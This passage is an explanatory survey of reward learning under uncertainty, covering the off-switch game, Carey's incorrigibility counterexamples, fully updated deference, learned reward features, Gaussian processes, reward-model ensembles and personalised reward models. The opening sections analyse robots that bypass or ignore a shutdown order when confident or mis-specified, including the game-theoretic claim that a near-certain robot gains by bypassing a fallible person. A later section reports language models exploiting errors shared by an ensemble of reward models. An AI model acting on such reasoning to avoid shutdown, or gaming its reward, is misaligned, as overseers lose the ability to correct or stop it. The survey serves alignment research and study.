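People can change the reward or stop the robot only if the robot lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to do so. In the game, a robot has a plan but does not know U, the plan's value to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait and let the person decide.

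A person who makes no mistakes allows the plan only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, for example when the plan is worth 7 if it is good and −5 if it is bad, and the robot is unsure which it is.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who makes no mistakes | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
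|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.20 | 4.20 | 3.58 |
| 99% | 6.88 | 6.93 | 6.23 |
| 100% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.30 |

A robot that is 60% sure should wait for either person. One that is 99% sure has almost nothing to gain from waiting, and it should bypass a person who is wrong one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the reward has a reason to avoid the off switch unless the person is perfectly rational. They don't think this is always bad, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

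Their argument requires the robot to be unsure whether its plan is good, but a robot that is unsure about the weights may still be sure that the plan is good. In the table example, B is worth 6 + λ, so its value is between 6 and 7 for every λ in the family. Suppose clearing the table this way would wake a baby, and the person tries to stop the robot. If the robot's features don't include babies, it can only conclude that the person has made a mistake, even if it knows nothing about λ.

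### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds counterexamples around errors of this kind. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot shares the person's reward but has to learn what it is. In Carey's basic game, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, while a safe action is worth 1 in both cases. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate 54 instead of −50.

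The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It can learn θ perfectly and still ignore an order to stop, because it calculates that continuing is worth 54 and stopping is worth 0. In 5% of games, the error coincides with θ = 1, which lowers the average value of a game by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, the game's expected value can't be positive, whatever the person does.

The earlier guarantees do not apply because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. For instance, if the robot assigns zero probability to θ = 1, no order can lead it to conclude that the risky action is dangerous. A missing feature has a similar effect because no parameter value then matches what the person wants.

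Carey then tries programming the robot to obey every order to stop. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one, shut it down. The average value becomes 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the off switch, the faulty version takes that route.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a robot without errors shuts down instead of being useful. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the robot will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

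Carey's main objection is that people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed. A switch that works only if the features, prior and code are all correct offers little protection then. Milli and colleagues' test checks for one kind of error, and a robot can still resist correction because of another. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something much smaller, such as a single verified module. Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that the robot should have a broader family of reward functions, but Carey doubts that anyone could make it uncertain about everything that might matter and still do the calculations.

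### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection that he called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because the person knows more about the reward would do even better to learn what the person knows and then act on it. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from an attempt to switch it off, so it has no reason to comply unless its own calculation already favours stopping.

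This can happen even when the posterior is wide. If the person's behaviour cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty, the robot gains nothing by waiting, so it maximises the average over the reward functions it still considers possible.

One reply is that this is how a robot with a correct model should behave. Milli and colleagues' result implies that a robot that understands someone's preferences serves them better by ignoring their mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which such an agent still shuts down whenever it should:

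- It can tell from its observations what the person's preferences are.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.
- It knows everything else that the person has observed.

Under these conditions, fully learning the person's preferences does no harm. But the first condition fails when the family leaves out something the person cares about, which is also when an off switch would be most useful. The reply therefore answers Yudkowsky's objection for a correct family but not for an incomplete one.

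Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two alternatives: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, or making it act as if shutdown will never happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward total can make an agent meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward so that it receives a high constant amount from then on. The paper proposes using several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task, which a weighted sum cannot express.

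The tampering part of the proof applies less directly to a robot that is trying to learn the person's reward, since giving itself more reward would not make the person better off. Strict priorities also leave the designer with the problem of defining which actions count as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues consider limiting how hard the agent optimises. They prove that even a reward carrying very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent stays close enough to that policy, provided that some starting policies that look equally good beforehand turn out better than others. The limit also reduces what a capable agent can achieve. They suggest that continually learning people's preferences might avoid this loss, but they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

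## Learned features and non-linear families

A designer who suspects that a family is too narrow can widen it. The wider family is more likely to contain a reward function that matches the person's preferences, but it also contains more functions that fit the person's behaviour by accident, so the robot needs more evidence or a stronger prior. The formula V(π) = w · µ(π), which lets a robot reuse old policies for new weights, may also no longer hold.

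### Teaching a feature by hand

The smallest change is to add the missing feature and keep the weighted sum. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person teaches the feature directly with a "feature trace", moving the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

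The person doesn't have to provide any numerical values. The robot assumes that the feature φ falls along the trace, and trains a small neural network to predict, for every pair of states in the trace, that φ is higher at the earlier state. The probability of this comes from the noisy-choice formula, with φ in place of the reward and β = 1. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the main tests, gives 465 pairs. Training also pushes φ towards the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end, which puts the traces on a common scale.

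The robot then fits weights to demonstrations or corrections in the usual way. When it learns from corrections, it asks for traces only if its confidence estimate β̂ suggests that no listed feature explains the person's push. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero and reuses the push to update the weights.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from the raw state. In three tasks on a real robot arm, one feature was missing. An expert gave up to ten traces to teach the feature, and up to ten demonstrations to train the deep network, which could also use the known features. The taught feature led to a reward closer to the true one with every amount of data. The deep network's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations.

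The expert also taught whole rewards from scratch. For a reward with three features, the robot received up to ten traces per feature and three demonstrations, while the deep network received up to 30 demonstrations. The two methods produced equally good behaviour when the reward depended only on distance from the table, but the taught features did better when the reward depended on two or three features.

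Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. They dragged the arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. When the robot added one of these features to those it already knew, it still learned a more accurate reward than the deep network, which was trained on an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When novices had taught every feature, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

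The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can work out what a robot is missing. Some features, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to trace. Because the method trains a single network for each feature, a posterior over the weights doesn't include uncertainty about the learned features, even when they came from only a few traces.

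Adding a feature also means that a robot that already has a coverage set must estimate the new feature's expectation for each policy in the set. Those policies may no longer cover every reward function in the larger family.

### Learning a feature from comparisons

A robot can also learn a feature from answers it already has. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) starts with four hand-written features for driving: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. It adds a fifth, the output of a neural network, and trains the network and all five weights together to predict which of two drives a person would prefer.

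Each of 15 licensed drivers answered 100 questions for training and validation and another 75 for testing. The learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original features already predicted best. With only the hand-written features, the best drives were nearly identical for all but one person. With the learned feature, the drives varied more, and all remained safe except that of the driver whose predictions had not improved.

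The fifth feature was harder to interpret than the other four. For most people it combined speed, heading and collision avoidance, so it overlapped with features that already had their own weights. For some people it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. The heading weight therefore no longer measures how much the person cares about heading.

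The designer's choice of inputs also limits what the network can represent. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which car was in front, so it could not represent a preference for being ahead. When Katz and colleagues added an input related to which car was in front, the feature for one driver showed that preference.

They kept a posterior over the four original weights while choosing questions, but then fitted the network and the final weights by gradient descent, which gave point estimates and no posterior over the learned feature. They also chose the questions to learn about the original features, and different questions might have been more useful for training the network.

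### Features proposed by language models

Language models can suggest features before the robot has any data, and much recent work on robots uses them this way while still modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features. Merker and colleagues, for example, allow for features that a language model extracts from a task description. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a person's spoken or written corrections to determine the features and demonstrations to determine the weights. The reasoning is that words are better for conveying which features matter, and demonstrations for showing how much each feature matters.

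*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method that recovers missing features one at a time. Simply prompting a language model for features or a reward function worked far better than chance, but tended to produce many irrelevant features.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that needs no trial runs. This is useful when trials are dangerous or expensive, as in setting lockdown rules or insulin doses.

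In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They list what people might care about, drop anything they can't measure with the available data, and write each remaining item as a short program. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a run.

The second stage learns the weights. EARS draws feature totals at random from the guessed ranges and treats each list of totals as an imagined trajectory. For lockdown rules, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The two options in a question differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. Some imagined trajectories could never happen, but answers about them still constrain the weights because the reward is a weighted sum.

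EARS selects the pair whose answer is most uncertain. If it assumes noisy answers, it measures uncertainty as the disagreement among ten small networks. If it assumes perfect answers, it finds the smallest and largest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) over all weights w that fit the answers so far, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two lists of totals. When these values have opposite signs, some of these weights favour one option and some favour the other, so the question is worth asking.

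Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In the most practical test, a language model answered the questions after reading a plausible written description of what the stakeholder wanted. For the insulin reward that stressed health risks, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote a reward function directly from the same description scored 0.27. A much more detailed description didn't help the directly written reward, which scored 0.21. On one of the traffic rewards, EARS scored close to zero, worse than direct writing.

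In another test, the answers came from the true reward, and EARS needed no more of them than methods that learned from real trajectories. This comparison may favour EARS. The true reward can't score imagined trajectories, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same trajectories they used for scoring.

No people answered questions in these experiments. A person may find comparing two sets of pandemic totals much harder than a language model does. EARS also used 1,000 or 2,000 answers in the tests with true rewards, which is a lot to ask of one person. Its measures of uncertainty cover only the weights, so they can't show that the two language models left something out.

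### Gaussian processes

If the reward remains a weighted sum of features, the features must capture every non-linear effect and interaction. Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning is difficult in practice for functions with many parameters, which restricts designers to simple forms. Bıyık uses Gaussian processes for more complex rewards.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that the rewards at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and that points with similar features have similar rewards. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards at two points vary together. A common choice is

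k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where x and x′ are lists of feature values, s is the standard deviation of the reward before any evidence, and aⱼ sets how quickly the reward can change with feature j. If aⱼ is zero, that feature has no effect.

Suppose the robot knows the rewards u at n points. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between those points, and k the list of kernel values between them and a new point. If the prior mean is zero, the reward at the new point has

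mean kᵀK⁻¹u and variance s² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

For example, suppose there is one feature, the noise level, and the robot knows that the reward at one level is 10. With s = 10 and a = 1, its beliefs about the reward at other levels are as follows.

| Distance from the known level | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

By a distance of 3, the robot is almost as uncertain as it was at the start. If the reward were instead a weighted sum of one feature, the robot would be sure of the reward at every noise level, including levels nobody had experienced, once it knew the weight.

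In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) learned such rewards from demonstrations. One test used a grid with coloured objects. Being within three cells of one colour was good if the agent was also within two cells of another colour, and bad otherwise. As with the gloves, no weighted sum of the separate features can express this. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. The linear methods did worse, even with 128 demonstrations.

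In a driving experiment, the demonstrator drove fast but slowed down near police vehicles. When features were divided into discrete steps, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new roads. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for weighted sums, and expect linear methods to do about as well as the Gaussian process when a designer already has good features.

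Inverting K is the slowest part of the computation. It takes time proportional to n³ and has to be repeated at each step of the fitting, so the researchers used only a subset of states as known points. The function they maximise can have several peaks, so they ran the search from several starting points.

Their robot, however, planned with the mean reward and ignored the variance. Levine and colleagues suggest that a more cautious robot could ask for demonstrations in states with high variance or avoid those states, much as the robot in Lavaland avoided unfamiliar terrain.

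*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process's uncertainty about the reward function to choose which questions to ask. Because the answers are comparisons, the exact posterior is intractable, so the paper approximates it with a Gaussian centred on its peak (the Laplace approximation). It also derives a formula for information gain that avoids sampling many functions for every possible question.

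They tested the method with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each gave secret scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn which shots they liked from two features of each shot, speed and angle. A weighted sum of speed and angle can favour only the extremes, such as the fastest shot furthest to the left, so it can't rank a target in the middle highest. Each method used 15 questions.

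| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Each person answered only five test questions, so the ratings are probably more informative. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the weighted sum learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

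The table K has two rows for every comparison, so 15 comparisons give a 30 × 30 table. With 1,000 comparisons it is 2,000 × 2,000 and takes about 300,000 times as long to invert. Bıyık and colleagues add that the method becomes slow with many features and that a designer still has to choose those features by hand.

If each step has its own reward, the robot can still plan with the posterior mean, as in the linear family. But to evaluate a policy under every reward function in the family, the robot needs to know how often the policy visits each combination of feature values, not just a short list of feature expectations. If the Gaussian process scores whole trajectories, as in the mini-golf test, the robot may not be able to plan one step at a time.

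### Neural networks that agree and are wrong

Neural networks can represent almost any reward function and learn from raw inputs such as text. They are standard for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in place of a person. But they may have millions or billions of parameters, which makes an exact posterior infeasible to compute.

*RewardUQ* (2026) surveys the substitutes. The most common is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. Their average prediction is the estimated reward, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty. Another is to train one network and apply the Laplace approximation to its parameters. A third is to have the network predict both a mean and a variance, but the variance mostly captures how inconsistent people's answers are, which more data won't reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable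 RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods generally helped identify reliable scores on three preference datasets, but none did so consistently.

An ensemble can detect only some kinds of error. Suppose network i gives an answer the score

rᵢ = r + b + eᵢ,

where r is the true reward, b is an error that all the networks share, and eᵢ is that network's own error. If the eᵢ are independent, averaging five networks cuts the typical size of this part of the error to about 45%. The shared error b stays the same however many networks there are, and it also cancels out of the differences between them. If five networks all score a long-winded summary about 3 points too high, and their own errors are around 0.1, the ensemble will look very confident.

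In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of error. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five versions of a language model that differed only in their pretraining seed. On a summarisation task, the 25 smallest models matched people's choices 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. But when two models built on different versions each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The models disagreed more about the unusual answers that optimisation tends to find than about familiar data.

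Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models. They worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs, because those networks had less in common, but separate pretraining runs are expensive. Even then, the language models learned to exploit errors that the members shared. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

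Comparisons show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so adding a constant to all of a network's scores for that prompt doesn't change the comparisons it predicts. Eisenstein and colleagues had to pull the scores towards zero during training, because otherwise these arbitrary constants would have made the median or minimum across networks meaningless.

Later work supports their conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with n unbiased reward models, the loss from optimising their ensemble shrinks as 1/√n, but that averaging can't remove mistakes they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that disagreement among evaluators gives no information about an error they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems as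 it trained. Late in training, the judges' scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Neural rewards for robots can also learn coincidental correlations. *Masked IRL* (2025) gave a reward network a written instruction along with the robot's state, and found that the network still relied on irrelevant details. The method therefore uses a language model to identify which parts of the state the network should ignore. This restores some of the structure that is lost when a designer doesn't specify a list of features.

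### Changing how outcomes are valued

All these families change how the robot scores an outcome, but they usually keep the assumption that people judge a risky option by its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of features but replaces expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

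The model makes two changes. It measures each outcome's value x from a reference point and makes losses count for more:

v(x) = xᵃ for gains, and v(x) = −L(−x)ᵇ for losses, with L greater than 1.

It also distorts probabilities, for example by

q(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᶜ),

which exaggerates small probabilities when c is less than 1.

Suppose a robot's route has some chance of a collision worth −10, and otherwise nothing happens. The table uses b = 0.88, L = 2.25 and c = 0.61.

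| Chance of collision | Expected utility | Prospect-theory value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 | −1.35 |
| 50% | −5.00 | −7.67 |

A robot that assumes expected utility would have to treat the collision as about 13 times as bad to explain the person's view of the first route, but only about 1.5 times as bad to explain their view of the second, so no single weight fits both. If the robot learned only from rare collisions, it would badly overestimate how much the person dislikes the collision itself.

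Tung and colleagues fitted the weights and the risk parameters together, using simulated users' comparisons of a simulated robot's actions among pedestrians. They ran each action 50 times in each scene to find its range of outcomes. When the users followed prospect theory, the new method chose better actions than the standard method, which kept making poor choices even with more data. The standard method did better when the users followed expected utility, because the new method's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

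A designer using this model must decide which parts of it the robot should respect. If someone exaggerates a 1% risk by mistake, the robot may serve them better by using the learned weights with the true probabilities. If they really want extra protection against rare disasters, the robot should plan with the distorted values. The person's choices look the same in either case. Planning with the distorted values is also harder, because a policy's value is no longer an ordinary average over outcomes and the usual step-by-step methods don't apply.

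### The families compared

The data column gives rough amounts from the experiments above, which used tasks of very different difficulty.

| Family | Data needed | Cost of inference | Cost of planning | Kind of uncertainty | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of listed features | Often tens of answers | Low for comparisons, higher for demonstrations | Low, since stored policies work for new weights | Posterior over weights | Attributes a missing preference to the listed features |
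| Weighted sum with taught features | About ten traces per feature and a few demonstrations, or about 100 comparisons | Moderate, with a small network for each feature | Low once the features are fixed | Weights only | Treats a badly taught feature as exact |
| Weighted sum with features from a language model | 1,000 to 2,000 answers in tests with simulated users | Little computation but many language-model calls | Low once the features are fixed | Weights only | Omits what the language model didn't think of |
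| Gaussian process | 15 answers with two features, more with many | Grows with the cube of the number of points | Higher, since a few feature expectations are not enough | Grows away from the data | Becomes slow with many features or answers |
| Neural ensemble | Often tens of thousands of comparisons | High, with several networks to train | High, usually with new training for each reward | Disagreement between networks | Is confident about errors that all members share |
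| Weighted sum with prospect theory | Comparisons of risky options | Moderate, with weights and risk parameters fitted together | High if the robot plans with distorted values | None in the tests, which used a single best fit | Confuses mistakes about risk with real caution |

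## Weighted features in language-model reward models

Reward models for language models are large neural networks, but most end in a weighted sum. A designer can therefore give each person their own short weight vector and measure uncertainty about those weights.

### One score for everybody

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a language model on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

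Training uses the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. It adjusts the reward model r to maximise the total, over all comparisons, of

log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where y is the preferred answer to prompt x, y′ is the other answer, and σ is the logistic function.

This formula does not depend on who made the comparison. If 51% of people always prefer answer A to answer B and 49% always prefer B, the best-fitting reward model scores A only 0.04 higher than B, just as it would if everyone were almost indifferent.

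*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 51–49 split to show why a single score serves people badly. If the language model always gives answer A, 49% of people get the wrong answer every time. If it gives A 51% of the time and B otherwise, everyone gets the wrong answer about half the time. A system with information about which group each person belonged to could give everyone the right answer.

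### A linear family inside the network

The last layer of a typical reward model takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The earlier layers compute that list from the prompt and the answer. If φ(x, y) is the list, the score is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

With its earlier layers fixed, the reward model defines a linear family whose features come from training rather than from a designer. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the log-probability of people's comparisons is still concave in the weights w. Standard training also adjusts the earlier layers, so the family changes during training.

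### One weight vector per person

In a reward-feature model, everybody shares the features φ, but each person h has a separate weight vector:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Barreto and colleagues train the reward model in two stages. First, they fit the shared features and the raters' weight vectors together, which requires an anonymous label showing which rater made each comparison. When a new person arrives, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights to a few comparisons, using ordinary logistic regression. A method that already has policies for many weight vectors, such as one built on successor features, can then use the new weights directly.

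How well the model works for new people depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons from each, n. Barreto and colleagues measure prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1. For any one predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in the training data differs from the average in the whole population by at most

(1 / 3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + D) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ).

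W is how much the error varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and D is how much the average error varies from person to person. Only W is divided by n, so more answers from the same raters cannot remove the effect of D. The table uses W = D = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.028 |

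For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. This is impractical for a reward-feature model, because one comparison is far too little to fit a rater's weights. For the predictor that training selects, the bound has an additional term that grows with the logarithm of the family's size. If everyone has the same preferences, the larger family brings no benefit and may need more data.

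The main experiments used simulated raters and about 61,000 training examples. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible raters. The model learned its own features without seeing these properties. With 32 features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their choices about 70% of the time.

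Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new person did no better than leaving it unchanged. The features the model had learned from pooled answers evidently did not capture how people differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed at chance with the ten comparisons in their prompt.

Barreto and colleagues also tested the model by having it choose among up to 40 candidate answers. The simulated raters preferred its choices to those of an ordinary reward model, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

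In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for human raters, and each run held one out to represent a new person. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, the researchers had removed examples on which the raters mostly agreed, and each reward model reflects the average opinion of many people. None of the experiments measured how well the method adapts to an individual human.

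### Factorising a table of answers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, propose the same kind of model under the name PReF, and they did test it with people. They start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Behind it is a table of probabilities,

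P = σ(ΛᵀΦ),

where each column of Λ is one person's weight vector and each column of Φ lists the feature differences for one pair of answers. With 1,000 people, 5,000 pairs and six features, the table has 5 million entries, but Λ and Φ contain only 36,000 numbers. A neural network learns to compute the features from the text, so the method also works for new answers.

Fitting Λ and Φ together is difficult because they multiply each other, which gives the likelihood many local peaks. Shenfeld and colleagues find a starting point by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few patterns, to the table of zeros and ones. They then improve it by maximising the likelihood. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs.

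The factorisation is also not unique, because for any invertible matrix R, replacing Φ with RΦ and Λᵀ with ΛᵀR⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weight vectors, which limits the scale, but a person's weight on any one learned feature still has no meaning apart from the other features learned in the same run.

For a new person, the robot's problem of choosing a question becomes the language model's problem of choosing two answers to show. Let ψ be the difference between the two answers' features. PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

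ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, where H = cI + Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of the person's choice, and c is a small constant that keeps H invertible. The formula favours differences that earlier questions have not explored. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

In simulations, language models judged PReF's tailored responses against the original model's. PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five comparisons from the user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Using more than about six features helped little when each user gave 40 answers.

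The human study had 28 volunteers. Each saw 30 prompts, each with two answers, and chose the answer they preferred. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was tailored to the volunteer. Volunteers did not know about this change. They preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

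This is good evidence that a few answers can be enough to improve on a default, particularly since the features came from simulated users. But the comparison was only with default responses, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like. The method also needs many people to judge the same pairs of responses. Few datasets include such judgements, and Shenfeld and colleagues had to use judgements from language models for one of their two datasets.

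### Disagreement, noise and missing data

If a reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either of two answers, there are at least three possible reasons, which call for different responses. People may disagree, each person may be inconsistent, or the model may have seen too few similar comparisons.

| Source | Asking one person repeatedly | Asking different people | Useful response |
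|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Gives the same answer | Gives different answers | Fit weights for each person |
| Noise | Gives varying answers | Gives varying answers | Average over more answers |
| Lack of data | Nobody has asked enough | Nobody has asked enough | Collect similar comparisons, or be cautious |

Disagreement and noise are easy to confuse because most datasets have only one judgement per person for each pair. Let p_h be the probability that person h prefers the first answer, and record each choice as 1 or 0. The variance of the choices is

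E[p_h(1 − p_h)] + Var(p_h),

where the first term is noise and the second is disagreement. If half the people always choose the first answer and half always choose the second, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If everyone chooses at random, they are 0.25 and 0. With one choice from each person, both cases look like a series of coin tosses. A second choice from each person would separate them.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model noise that varies from rater to rater. All raters share one reward function, but the rationality parameter β depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. β can be negative for raters who tend to choose the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights and the estimates of reliability. Fixing the coefficient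 of one characteristic sets the scale of the rewards.

They applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Older raters and those somewhat familiar with language models had higher estimated reliability. But the model cannot represent differences in taste, so a group whose preferences differ from the shared reward function looks unreliable even if every member is perfectly consistent. The estimates may therefore partly measure agreement with the majority.

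The method also gives confidence intervals for rewards that account for uncertainty about the raters' reliability. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data could not show which review was better.

That interval may be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent, but both scores use the same estimated weights. If the reviews have similar features, much of the error cancels, and an interval based on the difference between their features would be narrower.

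### Confidence sets and pessimism

When the features are fixed, lack of data has a simple geometry. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start with ŵ, the weights that make the observed choices most probable. They then define a confidence set that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ f².

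Here Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the n comparisons, and f shrinks roughly in proportion to √((k + log(1/δ)) / n), where k is the number of features. The set is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), narrow in the directions that the comparisons covered and wide in the others. If some direction never varied in the data, adding a small constant to Σ keeps the set finite.

A pessimistic estimate scores each answer with the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid. For an answer with features φ, this is

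ŵ · φ − f √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

Suppose 100 comparisons are between answers that differ by one unit of detail, and four are between answers that differ by one unit of humour. The estimated weights are 1 for detail and 1.2 for humour, and f = 0.2. We then compare an answer that is one unit more detailed than usual with one that is one unit funnier.

| Answer | Plain estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic estimate |
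|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Funnier | 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.18 |

The plain estimate favours the funnier answer, on the strength of four comparisons. The pessimistic one favours the more detailed answer.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers and prove that choosing by the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

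The plain estimate can go wrong when a kind of answer appears in only one comparison. If that answer is worse than its rival by 1 point, it still wins 27% of the time. A win makes its estimated score as high as the limits on the weights allow, and a policy that maximises the score will always choose it. Thousands of comparisons between other answers do not correct the mistake.

Pessimism works only if the data cover the best policy well. If the data cover the best answer poorly, the penalty will probably keep the policy from choosing it. Coverage of bad answers matters less, because the penalty steers the policy away from any answer the data cover poorly.

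The zero point also matters here, as it did for worst-case planning. Comparisons cannot determine the weight of a feature that the compared responses share, and penalising uncertainty about that weight can make the uncertainty look unlimited. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference feature vector before applying the penalty, and suggest using the most common one in the data.

The guarantee applies to fixed features and can be very loose. One factor in f grows exponentially with the largest possible score and is about 150 when that score is 5. The ellipsoid does not directly apply when the features change during training. The usual penalty for drifting from the original language model is a rough substitute, because it keeps the answers near those that people have compared.

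### Uncertainty penalties and reward hacking

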